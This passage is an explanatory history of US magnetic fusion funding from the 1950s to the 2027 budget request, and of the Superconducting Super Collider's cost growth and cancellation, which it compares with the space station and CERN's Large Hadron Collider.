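| 1999 | 230 | 235 | 29% |
| 2000 | 250 | 250 | 31% |

American fusion research began in secret at the Atomic Energy Commission. Plasma turned out to be much harder to contain than physicists had hoped, and in 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified their research. Adjusted for inflation, the American budget fell by 38% between 1960 and 1964, then stayed roughly level until 1972. Congress told the commission twice in the early 1960s to save money by choosing among its five approaches, but the commission refused because it thought the choice was premature. The tokamak, developed in a Soviet laboratory, soon overtook the American approaches.

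In 1967 the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy believed that researchers could show fusion to be feasible within 10 or 11 years. It had approved a plan to double the fusion budget by 1973, but withdrew its approval because money was short.

In the late 1960s Soviet physicists announced that their tokamak held plasma far better than earlier machines, and in the early 1970s Americans began to worry about energy supplies. These developments led Congress to raise the fusion budget 6.5-fold after inflation between 1972 and 1977. Congress wanted a long-term energy source, though nobody expected fusion to replace oil soon. Congress repeatedly voted more than the administration had requested, including $56.8 million for 1974 against a request of $47.5 million. In 1975 it authorised the $215 million Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, which was meant to reach breakeven.

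### The 1976 plan and the 1980 Act

In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over fusion from the Atomic Energy Commission, published a plan for reaching a demonstration power plant through a series of increasingly large test machines. The plan set out five funding paths. The fastest, called "maximum effective effort", would produce a demonstration plant in about 1990. The "aggressive" path would produce one in the late 1990s, and a moderate path in about 2005. The lowest path held funding roughly level and would never produce a plant. The administration chose a slower and cheaper course than the aggressive path. When officials told Congress that a plant could not be ready before 2005–2010, the atomic energy committee called the delay "unacceptable" and asked for a plant by the late 1990s.

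Three years later a House committee asked the Department of Energy, by then in charge of fusion, what it would cost to have a plant running by 1995 or by 2000. In 1981 dollars, the department estimated $12.1 billion for the earlier date and $11.9 billion for the later one. The faster plan would have cost less than 2% more in total, but it required more than $1 billion in some years, while the slower one peaked at $700 million. Rowberg thinks these high annual sums were probably the main reason the government did not choose the faster plan. Because Congress votes on funding every year, it has good reason to prefer a lower annual cost even when the total is almost the same.

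Congress then passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed on October 7, 1980. It set targets of an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant by 2000. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes this as a 20-year, $20 billion effort. Stephen Dean had written the 1976 plan and later ran Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion, so his account is informed but not neutral.

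The Act authorised spending, but Congress still had to appropriate the money each year, and it never appropriated enough. The department's slower plan needed about $22 billion in 2000 dollars over 1981–2000. The actual budgets in Rowberg's table add up to about $9.3 billion, or 42% of that. The United States spent less on magnetic fusion from 1951 to 2000 than the plan required for 1981–2000 alone.

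### Why the money fell after 1984

Fusion funding fell later than accounts of President Reagan's cuts usually suggest. His first budget cut the request for renewable energy research from $654 million to $242 million but raised the fusion request from $396 million to $460 million. The administration wanted companies to pay for technology that was close to market, and fusion was so far from market that it counted as basic research.

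In 1984, the Department of Energy alarmed the House Appropriations Committee by saying that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away. The committee recommended $64 million less than the department had requested for 1985, and Congress settled on a cut of $43 million. The White House then lowered its request from $483 million to $390 million for 1986. By 1988 the budget was 37% lower than in 1984, adjusted for inflation. Oil prices had also fallen from their peak of the late 1970s, which made a new energy source seem less urgent.

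The first large machine to be lost was a magnetic mirror, a straight tube with stronger magnetic fields at both ends that reflect escaping particles back towards the middle. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California spent most of a decade and about $370 million on the largest of these, MFTF-B. The laboratory finished it in February 1986, and the Department of Energy closed it before it ran any experiments. Rowberg attributes the closure to the end of budget growth. Dean says that as money declined, fusion managers cut other magnetic approaches to protect the tokamak. That choice was scientifically reasonable because tokamaks were holding plasma better, but the government had already paid nearly the full cost of the mirror experiment and got no results from it.

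The Compact Ignition Tokamak was designed as a small machine with strong magnets that would reach ignition, the point at which a plasma keeps itself hot without outside heating. Congress refused all its construction money for 1989, citing the budget. In 1990 a review panel assumed that the machine would go ahead and recommended raising the fusion budget from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. The department cancelled the machine in the early 1990s, and the actual 1996 fusion budget was 39% of the recommended amount.

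The programme next designed the Tokamak Physics Experiment (TPX), a machine that could run continuously. In 1993 the Senate Appropriations Committee worried that the investment might be wasted if other countries did not commit to building ITER, the much larger international tokamak that TPX would support. Congress ended TPX two years later by cutting the programme's budget. TFTR remained the last major tokamak the programme had built.

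### The cut of 1996

In 1995 a new Congress set out to reduce federal spending. Its cut to the fusion budget is often quoted, but the figures differ. Rowberg puts it at 40% below the previous year in one place and 40% below the request in another. The figures in *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee's Report on Restructured Program* (1996), from the American Institute of Physics news service, work out to 32% below the previous year.

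The 1996 cut is best described as "about a third", since Rowberg's funding table supports neither 32% nor 40%. Congress had provided $372.56 million for 1995, the department requested $366.05 million for 1996, and Congress voted $244.14 million. That is 33% below the request and 34% below the previous year, or 36% after inflation. The 32% figure comes from using a lower 1995 budget, $357.2 million. The 40% figure may come from the Senate's earlier proposal of $225.14 million, which was 40% below the 1995 budget. It also matches the inflation-adjusted fall from 1995 to 1997.

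Besides cutting the budget, Congress told the department to expect level budgets from then on and to restructure the programme around science. An advisory committee proposed replacing the old goal of a power plant with a mission to advance plasma and fusion science. The department renamed the programme Fusion Energy Sciences and dropped its target date. Congress later moved the programme from the energy account to the science account. In 1999 Michael Holland, a White House budget official, told a fusion meeting that his office judged the programme by scientific excellence, as it judged high-energy physics. By 2004 the engineering work was "a skeleton of what it once was", in Dean's words.

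The new direction benefited research on alternatives to the tokamak, which the programme had neglected since the 1980s. Congress wanted more of this work, and researchers got some money for it. In 2001 a National Research Council panel found that the quality of American fusion science was easily on a par with other leading areas of physical science. It also thought that organising the programme around science could bring a power source closer. Dean objected that the panel gave no arguments for this and had not examined the engineering.

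### The closure of TFTR

On a level budget of about $250 million a year, the department could not properly run all three of its main tokamaks: TFTR, DIII-D in San Diego and Alcator C-Mod at MIT. The advisory committee saw scientific grounds for running TFTR for two more years, but chose to close it during 1997 because the other two were already running below capacity for lack of money. With $275 million, it would have kept TFTR going into 1998.

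AIP's *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee Report* (1996) quotes the committee's explanation: "For lack of ~$25M, we are forced to terminate this program prematurely." The committee described TFTR as a $1 billion machine in a period of extraordinary productivity, and listed the self-heating of plasma among the subjects researchers would now be unable to study there. Congress then gave the fusion programme $232.5 million for 1997, less than either of these scenarios assumed.

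TFTR set a world record in 1994 by producing 10.7 megawatts of fusion power for about a second. It shut down in April 1997. The Associated Press' *Officials Pull Plug on Key Fusion Reactor* reported that experiments continued into its final hour. The Princeton laboratory's funding had fallen from $111 million in 1992 to a proposed $52 million. Later in 1997 JET, the European tokamak in England, broke TFTR's record by producing about 16 megawatts, and it kept running until December 2023. Some of the science that TFTR missed therefore went ahead in England, but American researchers lost their best machine for it. Tokamaks also differ enough that results from two are more convincing than results from one.

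The TFTR case is better documented than most interruptions, and the reviewers put their reason in writing. They thought the experiments were going well, but they were choosing among three good tokamaks, and with the same money they could have saved TFTR only at the expense of another. Keeping all three would have cost an additional $25 million, a small sum compared with what TFTR had cost.

### ITER

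ITER grew out of a 1985 summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Europe and Japan would share the cost of a tokamak large enough to demonstrate a burning plasma, one that heats itself substantially. Congress first funded design work in 1988 and for a while strongly supported the project. A Senate bill would have made ITER the main focus of American fusion research.

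The partners finished a design but could not agree to build it, mostly for financial reasons. Technical questions, some raised by American advances in tokamak theory, added to the delay. In 1998 Congress ended American participation. It doubted that the tokamak was the most promising technology and that the partners were "willing and able to meet their commitments". The other partners carried on and produced a cheaper design. The House Science Committee's leaders, some of them new since 1998, feared the country would be left behind and asked the energy secretary to reconsider the withdrawal. The United States rejoined on January 30, 2003.

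By leaving ITER, the United States avoided paying for about four years of negotiation, but it had no official part in the redesign. International agreements did not protect the American programme from Congress. They also made the programme harder to plan, because Congress hesitated over TPX while waiting for other countries to commit to ITER, then pulled the United States out of ITER partly because those countries had not committed.

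The partners, who include India, China and South Korea, are now building ITER in southern France. From 2020 to 2023 the project took about 30% of the American fusion budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024 ITER's managers delayed the start of deuterium–tritium operation from 2035 to 2039, after finding defects in major components and losing time to the pandemic.

### Was money the main constraint?

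Advocates of fusion often plot actual budgets alongside the funding paths in the 1976 plan, in charts like the one Dean published. After the early 1980s, the budgets fall well below the aggressive path. The advocates conclude that fusion is late because governments never paid for it. Critics answer that the plasma physics was harder than planners assumed, that each machine cost more than the last, and that no customer badly needed the product.

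The 42% figure supports the advocates. The plans depended on a sequence of machines, and the United States built none of those planned to follow TFTR. Dean thinks the Compact Ignition Tokamak would probably have achieved ignition by 2004. Rowberg, who has no obvious stake in the answer, accepts that, with full funding, a demonstration plant could "possibly" have been operating on the dates in the 1976 and 1979 plans. A task force for the energy secretary concluded in 1999 that researchers would eventually solve the basic problem of producing enough net energy for a power source.

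But none of this shows that the planners' dates were realistic. One test is to look at how official estimates changed while money was plentiful:

| Year of estimate | What officials expected | Approximate wait | Budget that year (2000 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Demonstration plant in the late 1990s | 25 years | $190 million |
| 1976 | Demonstration plant in 2005–2010, on the slower path | 30–35 years | $443 million |
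| 1980 | Demonstration plant in 2000, under the Act | 20 years | $724 million |
| 1984 | Practical fusion power | 40–50 years | $739 million |
| 1990 | Demonstration plant in 2025 | 35 years | $423 million |

Between 1974 and 1984 the budget nearly quadrupled after inflation, while the expected wait grew from about 25 years to more than 40. The steep cuts came afterwards, and the 1984 estimate seems to have helped cause them. The two estimates are for slightly different things, and officials in 1984 already knew Congress was not funding the Act, but this probably doesn't account for a difference of twenty years or so.

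By 2000, Japan and the European Union each had machines that had cost more than a billion dollars, and Rowberg describes their programmes as considerably larger than the American one. Neither closed its large tokamaks in the 1990s, and both have made important progress, but neither has built a demonstration plant. American cuts therefore cannot be the whole reason that fusion power is late. The cuts could still be part of the reason, since no other country paid for the full series of machines in the 1976 plan, and most were waiting for ITER. A committed group of governments has backed ITER for two decades, but it is still many years late, mostly because of manufacturing and organisational problems.

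The best American comparison is with inertial confinement, in which lasers compress a tiny pellet of fuel until it fuses. The nuclear weapons programme pays for most of this work because it helps scientists maintain the stockpile without testing bombs. Inertial confinement kept its funding while magnetic fusion's was being cut, and its researchers got the multi-billion-dollar National Ignition Facility in California. In 2004 Dean expected the facility to ignite a pellet in about 2010. It did so in December 2022, when the fuel released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Steady funding built the facility and kept the team together long enough to succeed, but ignition still came about twelve years later than Dean had expected. A power plant would have to repeat such a shot as often as ten times a second.

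Unlike the other arguments, weak demand explains why there was little money rather than why money might have failed. Congress funded fusion generously when energy looked scarce and lost interest as oil prices fell. Utilities had no pressing need for a plant that might arrive in 2000 or 2030, particularly a complicated one. Many fusion scientists disliked the tokamak as a power plant because its ring shape makes it hard to build and maintain, and in the early 1990s their objections helped slow the tokamak programme further. Dean cites studies that found tokamak plants could one day compete with other energy sources, but this result depended on assumptions about fuel prices and environmental rules.

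Underfunding very likely delayed fusion by many years, because researchers could not test a burning plasma without a machine large enough to make one. The evidence that full funding would have produced a working plant by 2000 is much weaker. The cancellations also removed the best means of settling that question, so people are still arguing over a chart from 1976. If engineers had built the Compact Ignition Tokamak and it had failed, Congress would have had a scientific reason to stop or change course in the 1990s.

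### Private money and the current budget

Private companies now spend more on fusion than the Department of Energy does. In a survey quoted by the Congressional Research Service, they reported raising $2.2 billion in 2025 and nearly $9 billion between 2021 and 2025. Most expected a commercially viable plant by 2035, and some before 2030. Companies have an interest in making optimistic forecasts, but investors are backing them with more money than Congress ever gave magnetic fusion in a single year. A Department of Energy expert noted in 2023 that companies were building the largest new American fusion experiments, as the government had done with TFTR.

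Federal funding has recovered too. Congress provided $790 million for fusion energy sciences in 2025 and $805.66 million in 2026. Prices have risen by roughly 80–90% since 2000, so after adjusting for inflation, the 2026 budget is somewhat more than half the 1977 peak.

The Department of Energy created an Office of Fusion on November 20, 2025. In June 2026 the department published a final roadmap, with contributions from more than 800 scientists and engineers, that aims for pilot plants and commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s. The roadmap relies heavily on private companies, while government laboratories would concentrate on shared problems such as materials that can survive inside a reactor. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap*, promises "sustained commitment", but its last section says that the milestones depend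 on future appropriations and that the department is not committing to any level of funding.

The administration was asking for less money at the time, as Marshall (2026) pointed out in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the White House requested $755.25 million for fusion energy sciences in 2027, $50.41 million less than in 2026, plus $10 million for the new office. The net cut would be about $40 million, or 5%. This is small compared with the cuts of the 1980s and 1990s, but the roadmap calls for new facilities, which are hard to start on a shrinking budget.

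Congress has so far resisted most of the cut. The House spending bill provides $800 million for fusion energy sciences, less than 1% below the 2026 level, and nothing for the Office of Fusion. A House subcommittee approved the bill in May (Picon, 2026, *House panel approves Energy-Water spending bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own energy bill on November 12. In September, Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Jay Obernolte introduced a separate American Leadership in Fusion Act (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026, *Lofgren and Obernolte Lead Introduction of American Leadership in Fusion Act*). Lofgren had sponsored an earlier fusion bill in 2001, which passed the House as part of a larger energy bill but had not become law by 2004.

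Europe is also trying to move from research to power plants. On December 2, 2026, the European Commission launched its first fusion strategy (European Commission, *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition*, 2026). The strategy favours no single technology and aims to have the rules and support for commercial fusion in place by 2034, according to World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026).

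In early December 2026, the American fusion programme was two months into the fiscal year without a final budget, and AIP gave December 11 as the deadline for funding. President Trump had signed the previous year's energy budget on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it covered (House Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

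## The Superconducting Super Collider, 1982–1993

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a particle accelerator in Texas, was the largest basic science project that anyone had attempted. Congress first funded its construction in 1989 and cancelled it in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion and workers had dug about a quarter of the main tunnel. This was much more abrupt than Congress's treatment of American fusion research, which it kept going for decades on too little money.

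### What the collider was for

The standard model, physicists' main theory of matter, was already very successful in the early 1980s, but nobody had found the Higgs boson, which the theory uses to explain why other particles have mass. Physicists look for new particles by colliding protons at nearly the speed of light, because some of the collision's energy can turn into matter. Heavier particles take more energy to make, and the theory did not predict the Higgs boson's mass.

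The SSC was to send two beams of protons in opposite directions around a ring 54 miles (87 km) long. Each proton would carry 20 trillion electronvolts (TeV), so two would collide at 40 TeV. The most powerful American accelerator of the time, at Fermilab in Illinois, reached 0.9 TeV per beam. Only part of the SSC's collision energy would be useful, because protons are bundles of smaller particles, and the collision that matters is between one particle from each proton, with roughly a tenth of the total energy. *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider* (Webre, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put the SSC's useful reach at 3–4 TeV. The effects that physicists most wanted to explain lay below about 1 TeV.

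Magnets keep the protons on their curved path. With magnets of a given strength, the ring's circumference has to grow in proportion to the energy, so a machine with half the energy needs roughly half as much tunnel and half as many magnets. The choice of 40 TeV therefore determined much of the cost.

### Why 40 TeV

In 1983 American particle physicists were losing to Europe. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, had just discovered two long-sought particles, the W and the Z, while Isabelle, an American collider under construction at Brookhaven in New York, had magnet problems. According to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, told the government's High Energy Physics Advisory Panel (HEPAP) that if it recommended cancelling Isabelle, he would support a replacement costing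 about ten times as much. The panel unanimously but unhappily accepted the offer.

The panel could have chosen a more modest option, finishing Isabelle while Fermilab designed a 4–5 TeV collider for about $600 million. Instead, the physicists advising it recommended a machine of 20–40 TeV. A year later, CERN's physicists decided to plan a collider of about 14 TeV, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in a tunnel that CERN was about to dig for another machine. Riordan (2016), a physicist and historian who spent many years studying the SSC, argues that this ruled out the lower end of the American range. A 20 TeV machine would have been too close to CERN's, and Congress might have asked why Americans didn't join the Europeans. He thinks physicists presented 40 TeV as a scientific necessity when it was mainly a political choice.

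The scientific case was better than this suggests. If the Higgs boson was very heavy, or if something else gave particles their mass, the evidence might have appeared only in collisions between the protons' constituents at energies of up to 2 TeV, beyond the LHC's likely reach. Before the late 1980s, few physicists realised that the Higgs might be as light as 0.125 TeV, the mass at which CERN found it in 2012. Wolfgang Panofsky, a senior accelerator physicist, suggested cutting the collider's energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars, but a panel convened by HEPAP (1990) thought it "very unwise" to shrink the ring.

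The Budget Office's 1988 study set out Congress's choice between the SSC and the LHC fairly clearly. Either machine would have more than enough energy for the phenomena of interest. The SSC had greater scientific potential. It also had a lower risk of technical disappointment, because the LHC needed stronger magnets than anyone had yet made. But the SSC would cost American taxpayers $3–4 billion more than a share in the LHC.

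### From $4.4 billion to over $11 billion

The SSC's estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion, the first official figure, to $11 billion, with inflation up to completion included in both. Most accounts start from $4.4 billion instead, which exaggerates the rise because that figure is in 1988 prices.

| Date | Estimate ($ billion) | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 2–3 | First rough figure |
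| 1987 | 5.3 (4.4 in 1988 prices) | First full design |
| 1989 | 5.9 | Disputed |
| January 1990 | 7.2 | Redesign and more realistic labour costs |
| January 1991 | 8.25 | Outside reviews |
| June 1993 | Over 11 | Costs left out earlier, and a three-year delay |

The rise to $5.9 billion is the hardest to explain. *Trying Times* (Physics Today, January 1990) attributed it to detectors and start-up costs, but the Budget Office's breakdown shows that the $4.4 billion figure already included both.

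The next cost increase followed a redesign. The original team had kept the price down partly by making the magnets' aperture, the opening the beam passes through, only 4 cm wide. Filling the ring with protons would take half an hour, during which each proton had to go round about ten million times without hitting the wall. The risk of losing protons is highest at this stage because the beam is widest at low energy and superconducting magnets produce their least even fields then. The unevenness also increases with distance from the magnet's centre. Once physicists could simulate individual protons through millions of turns, they found that the original design left too little margin for error.

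The designers widened the aperture to 5 cm, which keeps a beam of the same width in the more even part of the field but takes more superconducting cable. They added focusing magnets, which made the beam about 40% narrower. They also doubled the energy at which protons entered the main ring, from 1 to 2 TeV. Beam width is inversely proportional to the square root of energy, so this alone narrowed the beam by nearly 30%.

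The wider aperture often gets most of the blame for the SSC's costs. In the January 1990 figures, however, it accounted for only $300 million of a $1.3 billion increase. The higher entry energy cost $288 million, and bypass tunnels, which would let the machine run while physicists worked on a detector, cost $230 million. The remaining $480 million or so came largely from labour costs and manufacturers' profits that earlier estimates had set too low. (Later accounts put the whole redesign at about $2 billion.)

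Three groups then reviewed the new design and estimated its cost at between $8.4 billion and $11.8 billion. The highest estimate came from the Department of Energy's own independent cost estimators. In January 1991 the department told Congress the cost would be $8.25 billion, which the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Summary Audit Report on Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996) noted was lower than all three estimates. The Budget Office had warned Congress in 1988 that the department's four accelerators of the 1980s had cost on average 46% more than planned, after adjusting for inflation. Adding 46% to the SSC's first estimate gives $6.4 billion in 1988 prices, or about $7.7 billion with inflation, which is close to the figure that came as a shock in 1991.

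The last rise in the estimated cost had two sources, according to *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes, 1993), testimony to a House subcommittee from Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). First, the 1991 estimate had left out $1.2 billion that the department expected to come from other budgets or donors, mostly for detectors and for running the smaller accelerators before the main ring was ready. The department had always left such costs out of its accelerator estimates. Second, President Clinton's plan to spread construction over three more years, which was meant to reduce annual spending, added at least $1.6 billion.

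The SSC's managers had calculated that slowing funding to $650 million a year would make the project take another 18 months and cost another $570 million. They found that at $550 million a year they could never finish it, because overheads and inflation would eventually consume most of the money. Clinton's budget planned for $551 million in 1995 and $591 million in 1997, before a large increase in 1998.

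So the $11 billion figure, which did so much damage to the project in Congress, excluded the costs of managers' mistakes and low estimates. Managers had identified a further $2 billion in possible increases, of which they considered about $600 million likely, and had an $843 million reserve to pay for them.

### A site in Texas

Many physicists wanted to build the SSC at Fermilab. An existing accelerator there could have fed protons into the new ring, and experienced staff could have turned to other work when money was short. Riordan and two co-authors estimate that starting from nothing in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost. The Department of Energy's figures were lower, between $495 million and $1.03 billion, but left out the value of an experienced team.

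The department had little choice but to hold a contest for the $5 billion project, and twenty-five states proposed 43 sites. In November 1988, within days of George Bush's election as president, it chose the countryside around Waxahachie, south of Dallas, citing the terrain and cheap, empty land. Bush had made Texas his home, and the state's politicians were among the most powerful in Congress. Members of Congress from some of the losing states soon turned against the project and complained of "a whiff of pork".

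Texas offered about $1 billion and fought hard for the collider until the end. But by 1993 the state had lost Jim Wright from the House leadership, Lloyd Bentsen from the Senate and Bush from the White House.

### Foreign money

The Department of Energy counted on about $1.7 billion from other countries. By the end of September 1992 it had about $15 million in pledges, labour and materials from India, Russia and China, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992). None of the seven governments that officials had asked for large sums ever contributed cash. Some of them plainly could not pay what the department asked. The $25 million it expected from Canada, for example, exceeded that country's whole yearly budget for particle physics.

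Reagan's government had promoted the SSC as a way to restore American leadership, and only later invited other countries to help pay for it. By then the Americans had settled the design and the site. They had also rejected a proposal for a ring across the New York–Canada border because they thought Canada's offer of cheap electricity gave the proposal an unfair advantage. European governments were saving their money for CERN.

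That left Japan, whose officials hesitated because they doubted that Congress would finish the project. Japan's failure to commit then made Congress more doubtful. (Congress hesitated over a fusion machine, TPX, for much the same reason in 1993.) Neither Reagan nor Bush asked a Japanese prime minister directly for money. In early 1993 the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, drafted a letter for Clinton to send requesting $1 billion from Japan, but memos Riordan found show that White House staff advised against sending it. The National Security Council was more interested in Japanese aid to Russia.

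### Auditors and physicists

The SSC's contractor, an association of universities, had access to excellent scientists but no systems for running a construction project of this size. Its contract required a system to track work done and money spent against the plan. That system produced its first monthly report in December 1992, nearly four years after the contract began, and its figures were still unreliable the following June.

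Nobody could say how far the Super Collider as a whole was over budget or behind schedule. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) reported in February that work on the tunnels and buildings was 51% over budget and 19% behind schedule. If this continued, that $1.25 billion part of the project would cost $630 million more than planned. Department of Energy officials replied that it was too early to extrapolate, and later tunnelling contracts did come in below the estimates. But the department's inspector general also found that the construction subcontractor had rewritten its past reports, so that a $47.6 million overrun disappeared from one month to the next.

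The Department of Energy tried to take control and probably made matters worse. James Watkins, Bush's energy secretary and a retired admiral, distrusted academics as managers. He brought in an engineer from outside particle physics and a department official who could bypass the SSC's director, Roy Schwitters. Raddick describes a 2001 panel discussion at which Thomas Kirk, a former deputy director of the laboratory, recalled that the manager responsible for the magnets had no experience with magnets. Schwitters reportedly called the department's oversight "the revenge of the C students", which is unlikely to have helped him in Congress.

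Physicists in other fields worried that the SSC would take money from their research. At the peak of construction it would cost about $600 million a year, equivalent to 13% of all federal spending on basic research in the physical sciences. Officials promised that other research would not lose money, but Congress set a limited budget each year, and even particle physicists found money tight. Physics Today's *Victim of House Budget Balancing War, SSC Now Faces Uncertain Fate* (1992) reported that an official panel in 1991 expected cuts of about 9% in Fermilab's operations, 13% in Brookhaven's and 6% in university research if the SSC went ahead within a shrinking budget.

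Philip Anderson of Princeton, a Nobel laureate who worked on the physics of materials, was the most prominent of several critics who argued against the SSC in newspapers or at congressional hearings. James Krumhansl, who was president of the American Physical Society in 1989, told Representative Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, that the collider's value was "highly overrated". Boehlert says this conversation turned him against the project, and he later helped lead the campaign against it in the House.

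### The votes

In 1989 the House supported the SSC by more than three to one, as Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 108* shows. Support there collapsed between 1991 and 1992:

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 28, 1989 | House | 330 | 93 |
| 1991 | House | 251 | 165 |
| June 17, 1992 | House | 181 | 232 |
| 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 |
| June 24, 1993 | House | 150 | 280 |
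| September 30, 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 |
| October 19, 1993 | House | 143 | 282 |

The June 1992 vote surprised both sides. A few days earlier, a balanced-budget amendment to the Constitution had fallen nine votes short in the House, and the SSC was prominent in the first spending bill that followed. Members who had voted against the amendment wanted to show that they could cut spending without it. Two Texans had led the campaign for the amendment, and one of them, Joe Barton, represented the district that contained the SSC. The Senate saved the project that year.

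The end of the Cold War had also removed an old argument for accelerators. Presidents and Congresses had paid for them since the Second World War partly to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and particle physicists had unusual influence in Washington because they had helped build the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, between the last House vote for the SSC and the first against it. But the United States was also coming out of a recession, and the two effects on the vote are hard to separate.

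The deficit, then around $300 billion, was a leading issue in the 1992 election, which brought more than 110 new members into the House. According to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), 81 of the 113 new members who voted on the SSC opposed it. Their votes widened the margin of defeat, but without them the House would still have rejected the collider by about 200 votes to 115.

On June 22, 1993, two days before the next House vote, a campaign group opposed to the SSC released a draft report in which federal auditors questioned $216 million of its costs. The House voted 280 to 150 to end the project. The Senate again voted to keep it, so the bill went to a conference committee of both chambers. The House speaker kept the SSC's opponents off the committee, which restored the full $640 million for 1994. This annoyed even members with little interest in physics, because the House had voted against the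 project twice and the committee had ignored it both times.

On October 19 the committee's bill came back to the House. A supporter of the SSC tried to prevent a direct vote on it and lost 264 to 159. Jim Slattery of Kansas then moved to send the bill back with instructions to terminate the collider, and won 282 to 143. Two days later the conference committee met, and Slattery and Boehlert were finally admitted. The committee took two hours to agree to end the SSC and spend the $640 million on closing it down (AIP, *It's Over*, 1993).

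### Politics or poor management?

Boehlert told the House during the last debate that the SSC was "good science" but "not affordable science". Supporters see this as evidence that Congress cancelled a sound project for reasons unrelated to its scientific merit. The technical record supports this view. In August 1992 engineers successfully tested a chain of the main magnets together, and a chronology by a HEPAP panel, reprinted on RootsWeb's *Superconducting Super Collider (SSC)*, found no technical obstacle to finishing the machine, though the physicists on the panel had strong reasons to defend it. When the magazine *Science* polled the House members who had turned against the SSC between 1992 and 1993, most said that they still approved of the project but had to oppose it because of the deficit. The poll is only weak evidence, because politicians are likely to prefer that explanation to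 admitting that they had changed their minds about the science.

The vote of June 1992 is better evidence of the deficit's influence. The House had voted to keep the SSC by a margin of 86 a year earlier and now rejected it by 51, although the official price was still $8.25 billion. GAO did not report large construction overruns until later. Doubts about the price were already common, and the lack of foreign money was becoming harder to ignore, but new concern about the deficit seems the most likely reason for such a large change.

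The case against the managers is strongest for 1993. Opponents could quote GAO almost weekly, and the Senate majority for the SSC fell from 30 votes to 15. David Goldston, who then worked for Boehlert, later said that rising costs made the project look out of control and therefore easier to kill. Kirk answered that other large physics projects had doubled in price and still got their money. Both may be right, because a project can survive more easily if Congress learns of a doubling all at once than if it gets a new figure every year.

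The two explanations are also hard to separate. More than half of the last $2.8 billion cost increase came from the government's decision to save money by building more slowly, and politicians then cancelled the SSC because it was too expensive.

### The space station

The same House voted on the space station that month, facing the same deficit and with the same new members. The station had also had repeated cost increases and doubts about its management. Opponents came within one vote of removing its authorisation. Five days later, on June 28, the House voted 220 to 196 to keep its funding, according to AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993).

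The space station survived despite overruns and a large federal deficit, so those alone don't explain the SSC's cancellation. The most obvious difference is that the station supported far more jobs in more parts of the country. The SSC's managers had placed some 20,000 orders in 46 states, but most were small, and a spokesman for the laboratory complained that the project was big enough to be noticed but not big enough to have many defenders. The station also had foreign partners, including Japan, and NASA had just redesigned it. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, spent eight hours telephoning members of Congress before the vote, while Clinton and O'Leary only sent letters for the SSC in its final weeks.

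The space station survived in the House by a single vote, and a few absences might have reversed that result, but the collider lost by 130 votes the same week. The two projects had done almost equally well in the Senate the year before (63 to 34 for the station, 62 to 32 for the collider), so the difference had little to do with how Congress regarded expensive science. In the House, where each member represents one small district, the number of districts with something to lose mattered more.

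### How CERN protected the Large Hadron Collider

The LHC also went well over budget. Its cost rose about 54%, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs when CERN approved it in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. The SSC's estimated cost rose to $11 billion, which was about 33% above its official 1991 estimate but 86% above the $5.9 billion estimated in 1989. CERN's figure also excluded staff and contributions in kind, which brought the LHC's cost to nearly $10 billion. Dozens of its magnets failed in September 2008, which delayed it further, but no government cancelled it.

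The member countries' science ministries govern CERN through its Council, which generally decides by consensus. Each country pays according to the size of its economy. When the LHC's managers reported a large cost overrun in 2001, the Council dealt with it internally. *Tunnel Visions*, by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, is the fullest history of the SSC. It says that no parliament could call CERN's director to testify under oath, as the House did with Schwitters, and that the LHC faced no yearly vote on its survival. European governments often commit a fixed sum to large projects for several years at a time.

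Shared funding makes cancellation less attractive and more difficult, because a country that abandons a joint project saves only its own share and lets down its partners. The United States could save the whole remaining cost of the SSC, about $9 billion, and had almost no partners to offend. But shared funding does not always prevent a country from withdrawing. The United States left ITER, an international fusion project, in 1998.

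The Council also listened to the LHC's critics earlier. Its members had to consider the other sciences their ministries funded, and they would not approve the LHC until its planners had addressed those concerns and found money outside Europe. Canada, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States all contributed. American physicists who objected to the SSC had no comparable forum, and many spoke up only after construction funding had begun.

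The LHC also had the practical advantage of being built at an existing laboratory. CERN installed it in a 27 km tunnel dug for an earlier collider and used older accelerators to feed it particles. CERN's staff had worked together for years under a project leader, Lyn Evans, who had decades of experience with such machines. The SSC's managers had to recruit 2,000 people while building a new laboratory in Texas, and many senior physicists did not want to move there.

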